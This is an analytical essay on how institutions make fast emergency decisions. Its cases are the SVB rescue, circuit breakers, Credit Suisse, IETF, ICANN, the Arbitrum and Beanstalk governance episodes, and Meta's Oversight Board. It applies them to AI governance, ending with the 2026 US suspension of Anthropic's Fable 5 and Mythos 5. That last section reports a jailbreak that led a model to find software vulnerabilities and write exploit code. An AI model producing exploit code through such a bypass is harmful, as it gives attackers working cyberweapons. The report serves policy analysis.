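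### Silicon Valley Bank: several approvals in one weekend

On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies. They had asked for another $100 billion for the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits up to $250,000. More than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the limit. Companies that could not reach their money might have missed payroll, and customers of similar banks might have rushed to withdraw their deposits on Monday.

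The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which rules out paying uninsured depositors in full if that costs more. Congress allowed an exception in 1991 for cases that threaten the wider financial system, but made it hard to use:

- At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it in writing.
- At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must do the same.
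- The Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the president.

All of them agreed by Sunday evening, about two and a half days after the bank closed, and both boards voted unanimously. They made the same exception for Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. The Federal Reserve set up a new lending programme for other banks, a step that also needed the Treasury Secretary's approval. Depositors had access to all their money on Monday morning.

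Tsebelis's theory predicts that veto players who want the same thing need not slow a decision much, and nobody here wanted a wider bank run on Monday. The boards were small, they could all consider the case at the same time, and the law specified exactly whose agreement they needed. They also had to decide before the markets opened, a deadline no one could move.

The approvals also made three institutions take responsibility for protecting uninsured depositors, which was a large favour to some wealthy companies. The law also required the Government Accountability Office to review the decision and the FDIC to recover its losses through a special charge on banks. The FDIC first estimated the cost of protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors at $15.8 billion. Critics say that large depositors now expect a rescue and will take less care in choosing a bank. A later review cannot easily remove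 that expectation.

Supervisors had moved slowly in the year before that weekend. The Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 found that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was, and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The emergency procedure limited the damage from a failure that ordinary supervision might have prevented.

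### Trading halts: when the trigger causes a rush

An automatic trading halt takes effect without anyone having to decide at the time. After share prices in New York fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, American exchanges wrote rules that stop all trading when the market falls by a set amount. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire these rules because people write them when calm. China adopted a similar rule in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week.

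| | United States, March 2020 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First halt | 15 minutes after a 7% fall | 15 minutes after a 5% move |
| Next step | Another 15 minutes after a 13% fall | Closed for the day after a 7% move |
| Closed for the day | After a 20% fall | After a 7% move |
| Days on which a halt began | 9, 12, 16 and 18 March | 4 and 7 January |
| Days on which the market closed early | None | Both |
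| What happened to the rule | The exchanges kept it | Regulators suspended it after four trading days |

After the first halt in China, a further move of two percentage points ended trading for the day. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a strong reason to sell at once, which pushed prices toward the limit. On 7 January, trading resumed at 9:57 in the morning and ended for the day about two minutes later. In the United States, prices had to fall six more points after the first halt to trigger a second, which would also last only 15 minutes, and 13 more points to close the market for the day. Investors there could expect to be able to sell later that day.

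Economists call this rush toward a limit the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it. A working group of American exchanges and other firms studied March 2020, found no significant magnet effect, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Its members had a stake in the rule, but trading did resume in an orderly way each time.

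The comparison is limited because the two markets differ in more than their rules. Chinese share prices moved more from day to day, so a 5% trigger was easier to reach, and small investors did most of the trading. The American halts also came while the Federal Reserve was taking huge steps to support the economy. Even so, the Chinese rule failed in the way the theory predicts, and the speed of the second fall on 7 January is hard to explain without it.

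A trigger for AI could cause a similar rush. If a developer knew that a certain test result would freeze all releases for months, it might publish a model's weights before taking the test. A short first stop, with a wide gap before any longer one, would reduce this incentive. A ban on publishing before the test was complete would remove most of it, because the developer could not avoid the freeze by publishing early.

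### Credit Suisse: strong powers that came too late

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had frequent contact with Credit Suisse, a bank with a long history of scandals and losses. FINMA's own review, published in December 2023, describes 108 on-site inspections between 2018 and 2022. These produced 382 demands for improvement, 113 of them about high or critical risks. FINMA had also opened 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012.

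FINMA's strongest power was to take control of the bank's restructuring. It could have replaced the managers and turned some of the bank's debt into shares, so that investors would bear the losses. But the law allowed this only if the bank was at risk of insolvency, and on paper Credit Suisse had enough capital almost to the end. Its customers had lost confidence in it, though, and withdrew 138 billion francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017, which had made the bank look stronger than it was.

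On 15 March 2023, days after the American failures, the bank's largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and the share price collapsed. By Sunday 19 March, the government had arranged a sale to UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. It used emergency powers under the constitution to allow the sale without a vote by either bank's shareholders. FINMA had a restructuring plan ready, but Swiss officials feared that using it would frighten markets around the world. FINMA also ordered the bank to write off bonds worth about 16 billion francs. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that this order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and FINMA appealed.

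FINMA seems to have lacked a rule that turned repeated failure to comply into a stronger order. Its hundreds of demands show that it had recognised many of the problems, and it had measures between a warning and its most drastic power. Its defenders can say that it lacked other useful smaller powers, such as the power to fine a bank, and that its strongest measure could have set off the panic it was meant to prevent. Officials commonly keep issuing warnings when their only alternative is a drastic measure.

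### Which features went with timely action?

The number of people who had to agree does not explain which decisions came in time.

| Decision | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting depositors at Silicon Valley Bank | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary | About 2½ days after the bank closed |
| US trading halts | Nobody, once prices had fallen far enough | Immediate |
| COVID-19 emergency | One official, after expert advice | 30 days after the WHO learned of it |
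| Mpox emergency | One official, after expert advice | 77 days after the WHO learned of it |
| Ebola emergency | One official, after expert advice | 138 days after the WHO learned of it |
| Restructuring Credit Suisse | Mainly the supervisor | Never used, after years of warnings |

The decision with the most compulsory approvals was among the fastest, and two that depended mainly on one body were the slowest. In the fast cases, either a numerical threshold started the procedure automatically or everyone could see a deadline, and people knew in advance who had to agree. In the slow cases, an official had to judge whether a condition such as "extraordinary event" or "risk of insolvency" had been met, and would be blamed for a false alarm. No rule set a deadline for that judgment.

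The American and Chinese measures caused harm for different reasons. The American emergencies began easily and lasted because the president could renew them alone. China's trading rule acted immediately, but its two limits were too close together. Whoever wrote each rule thought carefully about how to start the emergency measure but too little about what people would do once it existed.

This evidence supports only modest conclusions. The cases are famous ones, and people remember emergency procedures mostly when they fail or when the danger was great. Nobody has counted the outbreaks for which the WHO was right not to call a committee, or the weak banks that FINMA rescued with a private warning. Each case also has several possible explanations. Silicon Valley Bank's regulators faced a visible deadline, but they also had the experience of 2008, and a bank run is easier to recognise than a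 new disease. There are too few cases to separate these causes.

The difference in deadlines probably matters most for AI. When a bank fails, regulators have to act before markets open on Monday, whereas the OpenAI engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 had no deadline for deciding what it meant. Their situation was more like Ebola in the spring of 2014 than a bank run. An AI emergency procedure would therefore have to set a deadline, for example by requiring a named official to decide within 48 hours of a listed warning sign and to publish the reasons for any decision not to act. This would force the official to make a decision, even if it turned out to be wrong.

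## How do bodies without a government act fast while many parties keep a say?

A government official who must decide within 48 hours can rely on courts to enforce the decision. The engineers who write internet standards, the companies that sell domain names and the people who run a blockchain have no common government and manage shared systems through contracts, software and voluntary cooperation. People who feel ignored can often refuse to use the result. AI developers, evaluators and users in different countries often deal with one another on similar terms.

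### Rough consensus and appeals

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that computers use to exchange data. Anyone can join a working group by signing up to its mailing list. Because the IETF has no formal members, a company could win a vote by signing up its employees. Working groups therefore look for "rough consensus", and each group's chair judges whether the group has reached it.

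The engineer Pete Resnick describes the method in a guide for chairs, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014). A chair may ask the people in a room to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly how strong each side is without producing a count, and the chair can then ask the opponents for their reasons. An objection counts as answered once the group has understood it, considered it and found a good technical reason to go ahead anyway, even if the objector still disagrees.

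Suppose an engineer objects that a new data format will slow down older devices. If the group checks and decides that the extra security is worth a small delay, the chair may go ahead even if the engineer still objects. If nobody has looked into the problem, the chair should wait, even if a hundred people are in favour and only five are against. Resnick argues that five in favour and a hundred against could be rough consensus, if the group has already answered all of the hundred's objections.

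This method protects a reviewer who has noticed something that everyone else missed. In a panel that needs three objections to stop a release, the others can outvote that reviewer without examining the problem. A rough-consensus chair would have to get the problem examined first. But the method depends heavily on the chair, who decides whether an answer is good enough. Under IETF rules, 51% is too little for rough consensus, and the rest is left to the chair's judgment. Resnick's guide doesn't bind chairs, and a reviewer objected in October 2013 that a draft of it proposed fundamental changes to IETF practice while claiming to explain that practice.

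A participant who thinks a chair got it wrong can appeal, one step at a time:

1. The participant first raises the complaint with the chair.
2. The next step is the area director, who supervises the working groups in one technical field.
3. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up mainly of the area directors, can then review the decision.
4. The Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee, has the last word on technical merit and on whether people followed the rules.
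5. The trustees of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, hear only complaints that the rules themselves are unfair.

The participant has two months to appeal. By design, the rules set no fixed deadline for answering the appeal, so a determined objector can take up a lot of other people's time.

Standards take years to finish. Engineers published the first draft of TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, in April 2014 and the finished standard in August 2018. Stephen McQuistin and colleagues found in 2021 that the median time from first draft to publication rose from about 15 months in 2001 to more than three years in 2020.

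The IETF can work slowly because it does not have to handle emergencies itself. In the same month as that first draft, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting web traffic. OpenSSL's developers released a fix the same day without asking a working group. Rough consensus would suit the slow parts of AI governance, such as agreeing on how to test a model or which findings should trigger a stop, but somebody else would need the authority to order the stop.

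### ICANN's one-year rule

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, coordinates the domain name system. It has contracts with registries, which run endings such as .com, and with registrars, which sell individual names. These contracts required the companies to publish the name, address and phone number of nearly everyone who registered a domain. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers used the directory, known as WHOIS, to find out who was behind a website.

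The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made it legally risky to publish much of the registration data for internet domain names. ICANN normally changes its policies through a long negotiation among companies, users and other groups. But its contracts with domain name companies also let its board adopt a temporary policy by a two-thirds vote if one is needed immediately to keep the domain name system stable or secure. ICANN's *Reaffirming the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* says the board must start the full process at once. The board must also renew the temporary policy every 90 days, for no more than a year in total, whereas an American interim final rule has no fixed end date.

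| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR, to take full effect on 25 May 2018 |
| 11 May 2018 | ICANN shows the first draft of its temporary rule to the board and the public |
| 17 May 2018 | The board adopts the rule |
| 25 May 2018 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 July 2018 | The full policy process begins |
| August and November 2018, January 2019 | The board renews the rule for 90 days each time |
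| 20 February 2019 | The team of stakeholders finishes its report |
| 15 May 2019 | The board adopts most of the recommendations |
| 20 May 2019 | An interim policy takes over and keeps the temporary requirements |
| 21 February 2024 | ICANN publishes the permanent policy |
| 21 August 2025 | Companies must comply with the permanent policy |

The temporary rule told companies to hide most personal details from the public directory but to keep collecting them. ICANN had largely caused the emergency itself. In its *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018), ICANN says it had spent a year consulting companies, governments and data-protection authorities. Yet its *Board Activities and Meetings* shows that the public first saw a draft six days before the vote. Registrars then had eight days to put the rule into practice. GoDaddy, Tucows and others had warned that they would need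 at least six months for such a rule, according to a letter reproduced by Domain Mondo (2018), a blog about the domain industry.

ICANN soon learned that a court might not enforce its contracts. On the day the rule took effect, it asked a court in Bonn to order EPAG, a German registrar, to keep collecting the details of each domain's technical and administrative contacts. The court refused within a week.

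The one-year limit sped up the stakeholders. The GNSO Council's *Expedited Policy Development Process Initiation Request* (2018) started the full process. The council manages policy for domain endings such as .com, and its groups include registrars, businesses and noncommercial users. The team it set up had to agree before the board's power ran out, and it delivered its report in seven months. The board's power lasted four 90-day periods and ended on 20 May 2019, when the interim policy replaced the temporary rule.

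After that, the pressure disappeared. The team had wanted the permanent policy to take effect by the end of February 2020, but companies did not have to follow it until five and a half years later. The temporary rule could last at most one year, yet its requirements stayed in force, mostly unchanged, for more than seven. ICANN still kept to the one-year limit, because the requirements continued under an interim policy based on recommendations that the stakeholders had approved.

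The delay hurt investigators more than privacy advocates. Privacy advocates already had most of what they wanted from the temporary rule, so they could wait. Investigators had lost their easy access to data. They got a central system for requesting hidden data only in November 2023, and registrars could choose whether to take part. A stricter sunset clause would have ended the requirements after a year, whichever policy contained them. But that would have returned registrars to contracts that conflicted with European law, so hardly anyone would have believed the threat. A better design might have made the interim policy less favorable to whichever side gained from delay, for example by requiring registrars to answer investigators' urgent requests until the permanent policy was ready.

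### Arbitrum's Security Council

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, so that no single company controls it. Arbitrum One is a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain it depends on. Holders of a token called ARB govern Arbitrum through an organisation called the ArbitrumDAO, in which each token carries one vote. They have delegated emergencies to a Security Council of 12 people. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* provides three ways to change the network's software:

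| Route | Who must approve | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action | 9 of the 12 council members | None after approval |
| Ordinary council action | 9 of the 12 council members | About 18 days after approval |
| Constitutional vote | More tokens for than against, with a minimum turnout | At least 42 days from the first poll |

The waiting period lets users who dislike a change withdraw their money before it takes effect. Ordinary council actions needed only seven signatures until the ArbitrumDAO voted to raise the number to nine.

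Requiring nine signatures makes abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to gather enough members to act. If each member had an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others, the council could act in that time only 79% of the time. If it needed only seven signatures, that would rise to 98%. Keeping the nine-signature rule but raising each member's chance to 90% would give 97%, so paying members to stay on call could be better than lowering the threshold.

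Token holders elect six council members each year for two-year terms. Until a reform in 2025, they voted every six months for one-year terms. Frisson proposed the change, citing voter and candidate fatigue. The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three people on the council. Four members can block any action by refusing to sign, so the recommended limit would keep a single organisation from holding a veto. Token holders can remove a member early if turnout is high enough and five-sixths of the votes cast favour removal. They can also reduce the council's powers or abolish it.

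After an emergency, the council must publish a full report explaining what it did and why. The constitution allows emergency action only in "a true security emergency" and gives the example of a flaw that could seriously compromise an Arbitrum network.

In April 2026, the council used this power after thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate cryptocurrency project, over a weekend. Late on Monday night, New York time, the council froze 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, in an account linked to the theft. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the amount stolen. A 42-day vote would have given the thieves plenty of time to move it.

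According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council changed a piece of Arbitrum's software so that it could send a transaction as if it were the account's owner. It then moved the ether to a holding address and restored the original software, all in a single operation. Only a further decision through Arbitrum's governance can release the money. Law-enforcement officials had given the council information about the thief's identity, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026).

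Most people who replied to the announcement praised the result, but several were uneasy about the method. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nine people had shown they could impersonate any account this way, for any purpose. Others asked who may request such an action, and wanted published criteria and a deadline for the later vote. They had a good case, because the theft involved another project's money and did not obviously threaten Arbitrum's own network. That makes it debatable whether the theft was the kind of emergency the constitution describes.

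A council can also have much narrower powers. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain accounts, has a council of eight, and any four of them can cancel a malicious proposal after token holders have approved it. ENS DAO says it created the council because its treasury is large and few people vote. The council's mandate lasts two years, and a proposal by katherine.eth to elect its successor raises the requirement to five signatures and adds a way to remove members who exceed their powers. Such a council could not have recovered Kelp's money, but it could also do much less harm if misused, which is a reason to let fewer people activate it.

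### The Beanstalk attack

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project on Ethereum, gave emergency power to its voters rather than a council. According to the security firm Halborn, a proposal normally went through a longer process, but voters holding two-thirds of the voting power could carry it out after 24 hours. People got votes by depositing money in the project.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals, one of which would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. The next day, once the 24-hour waiting period had passed, the attacker took out a "flash loan", which needs no security because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts the loan at more than $1 billion. The attacker deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal,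 collected the funds and repaid the loan in a single transaction, so nobody had time to respond.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept about $76 million, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. Beanstalk's developers could do little except offer the attacker $1.8 million for returning 90% of the money, as Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*.

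The two-thirds requirement gave no protection against someone who could borrow votes for a few seconds. rekt.news' *Beanstalk* attributes the attack to the combination of borrowed votes and the lack of any delay between approval and execution. Fixing either weakness would have stopped it. Arbitrum addresses both weaknesses for proposals by token holders by recording who holds the votes before voting begins and requiring a delay after a proposal passes. The Beanstalk proposals were also public for 24 hours before the vote, but a waiting period protects people only if somebody reads the proposals and can cancel a bad one.

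An emergency procedure for AI would face a less mechanical version of this attack. A developer that wanted a quick approval could fill a meeting with friendly experts or call it when opponents were asleep. Fixing the list of voters beforehand would prevent the first, and counting absent members as objecting would prevent the second. The shortcut would also be safest if it let a few people suspend a model quickly but left any release of its weights to the normal procedure. Beanstalk's shortcut let voters empty the treasury, a permanent decision that a real emergency would seldom require.

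### The Oversight Board's fast track

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's members are independent experts from around the world, and Meta pays them through a trust whose money it cannot take back. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta is free to reject these recommendations.

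The Oversight Board introduced expedited reviews for urgent cases in February 2023, because a standard case takes about 90 days. Meta usually refers the case, and the board's co-chairs decide whether to accept it. A small panel then rules within 30 days, or in as little as 48 hours if necessary. The ruling binds Meta, but the panel takes no public comments.

The Oversight Board used this procedure once in 2023 and once in 2024, for two posts each time. The 2023 posts were videos about the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed attackers taking an Israeli woman hostage on 7 October 2023, and the other appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The board ruled in 12 days that Meta should not have removed either video. Meta had already restored both with warning screens, so the ruling required no further action.

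The second pair dealt with posts about armed groups that supported the government in Venezuela after the disputed election of July 2024. *Board Issues Expedited Decision About Post-Election Violence in Venezuela* (2024) explains that the board took 14 days, agreed with Meta's decision to leave up one post and told it to restore the other. In *Anti-Colectivos Content in Post-Election Venezuela* (2024), Meta said it would comply within seven days. So only one of the four rulings required Meta to change anything.

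The 12 and 14 days also exclude the time before the board accepted a case. It announced the first cases 61 days after the 7 October attack, so most of the delay came before the formal process began, as it did with the WHO's Ebola committee. In 2024 the board published 32 standard decisions and two expedited ones, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. A fast track does little good if people seldom use it, and a company that controls most referrals has no strong reason to send its worst mistakes there.

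The board has more influence through its ordinary recommendations. It reported in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025) that Meta had carried out 75% of more than 300 recommendations. But Meta still makes its largest decisions alone. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, a change the board called hasty three months later. Jan Penfrat of the digital-rights group EDRi said that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" (Dawn, 2025).

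In a public statement in October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing accounts belonging to the American protest movement No Kings before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his re-election campaign. It said human reviewers should have caught such mistakes earlier, but Meta did not have to act on the statement. An outside board for an AI company could have the same problem if the company chose which cases the board saw and had to obey it only on single decisions, such as whether to restore one customer's access.

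### Who is heard when time is short?

Processes that anyone may join are mainly accessible to people with time. Suppose a proposal takes 60 hours to study properly. A company with five full-time specialists could finish in a day and a half, while a volunteer with five hours a week would need 12 weeks. A two-week consultation would exclude the volunteer, even though anyone may comment. ICANN's stakeholder team met at least twice a week for months, which is easier for people whose employers count the meetings as work.

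Money and language also affect who has a say. IETF participants can do nearly everything by email, but those who can afford to travel to its meetings get to know the chairs who will judge their objections. The IETF works in English. ICANN translates many of its documents, but six days is too short for a group in another country to translate a technical draft, discuss it and reply. In the ArbitrumDAO, people can buy influence directly. A formal proposal needs the backing of a million tokens, so most users can propose a change only if large holders support them.

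Shortening a process makes these inequalities worse, because the people who already follow the subject can respond first. The Oversight Board has received more than 11,000 public comments on its cases, but none informed its expedited decisions. There are three main ways to preserve some of the public's influence.

One way is to consult people beforehand about what should count as an emergency. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta held a forum with outside groups and then, in August 2022, adopted a crisis protocol with preset criteria. People can discuss such criteria for months without delaying urgent decisions. In AI, hospitals, security researchers and civil-rights groups could help decide which warning signs should suspend a model and which services should keep running meanwhile. They can do this only if they see a draft, and in mid-October 2026 the US government had still not published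 its framework for reviewing frontier models. Advance consultation also misses events that nobody imagined. Arbitrum's token holders approved emergency powers with software flaws in mind, and Arbitrum's council used them to seize a thief's money.

Another option is to reserve seats for groups that would otherwise be absent. ICANN's team had six seats for noncommercial users, three for governments and three for registrars, among others, so no group could take over by sending more people. Reserved seats can work even when a decision must be made within 48 hours, if each seat has a deputy and somebody is always on call. The members don't need a veto. A patients' representative who can demand a written answer to an objection, as in rough consensus, may still prevent a mistake. The organisation should pay these members, or the seats will go to people whose employers can spare them.

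The remaining method is to let a larger group ratify the measure afterwards, with a default outcome if it never votes. The money Arbitrum froze stays frozen until Arbitrum's governance acts, which protects the victims but would be hard on an innocent owner. If a freeze lapsed automatically, low turnout could let a thief recover stolen money, and low turnout is plausible because Arbitrum's voters were tired enough of elections to halve the number of elections they hold.

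A reasonable compromise would be to end an AI model's suspension after 30 days unless a standing assembly with reserved seats had voted to extend it. Members would have a duty to vote, so the result would depend less on who was paying attention. The assembly would also have to vote before the model's weights could be published.

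## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models out of use about a day after receiving a warning, without a vote by any legislature or outside panel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known time the US had applied export controls to a specific frontier model.

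Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, and they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
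|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The department allows limited access to Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group |
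| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to both models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 4 August | The White House briefs companies on its review framework |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

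Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

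The rule applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called Lutnick after realising the letter would have this effect. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

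### What evidence did the government have?

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said that night that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the Amazon report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked Fable 5 only what ordinary defenders would ask.

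The administration described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

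Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution. But anyone with the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, and Kessler offered the committee nothing to rebut it. On the public evidence, the jailbreak alone was a weak reason for a worldwide recall.

Officials may have had other reasons, which would have called for different remedies. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, a condition Anthropic could do nothing to meet (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A later report suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this claim rested on a single source and that, according to Anthropic, nobody in the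 government had raised it.

Trust had also broken down before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls.

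### What legal power did it use?

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep American technology from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

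The regulation names particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered all foreign nationals, including those from close allies. It is also doubtful that using Fable 5 from abroad counts as exporting it, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the model stays on a server. BIS had advised companies three times that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export laws, which would have been unnecessary if the laws already covered it.

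The government could argue that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the original program from object code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

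Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more favourable. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information about cyberattack tools. That argument supports a ban on certain answers better than a ban on the whole model, unless the safeguards that filter the answers have failed, and the evidence that they failed is disputed.

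No other department had to approve the order. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their formal agreement. By contrast, the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors needed three separate approvals but took only a weekend.

Anthropic had no quick, independent appeal. A company can normally appeal a BIS decision to the bureau's under secretary, but the under secretary was Kessler, who reports to Lutnick. As with BIS's rule on remote access to chips, companies couldn't use the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, though they could still argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers. The first to try this was an Anthropic customer, Legion, a litigation-technology startup with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US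 over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

Congress could only ask questions about the ban. In a letter dated 18 June 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo), two House members from each party asked Lutnick what would end the ban and who would decide.

### What Anthropic conceded

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The company argued that it had already dealt with the flaw, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, according to a US official quoted by Axios. Although Anthropic considered the flaw minor, it then trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers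 more often.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its foreign employees and to organisations on an approved list. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

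Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and agreed to help write a common industry standard. Some of this work was already under way, and Anthropic never accepted that the order had been justified. But it had given the government a regular role before each major release, although no law required it to.

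### The request to OpenAI

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said the request was made because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

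About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The two accounts differ on whether officials could veto a customer or only had to be told.

A request like this is harder to challenge than an order, because officials cite no law and there is no order for a court to strike down. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's executive order. That makes it hard to call OpenAI's agreement voluntary. However, OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, and it might have accepted a short delay anyway.

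### Executive Order 14409

Under the order of 2 June, the NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The decision depends on classified tests of a model's ability in cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

The voluntary government review lasts up to 30 days and comes before even a limited release to other trusted partners, whom officials and the developer choose together. The text in the Federal Register rules out a mandatory licence and creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days.

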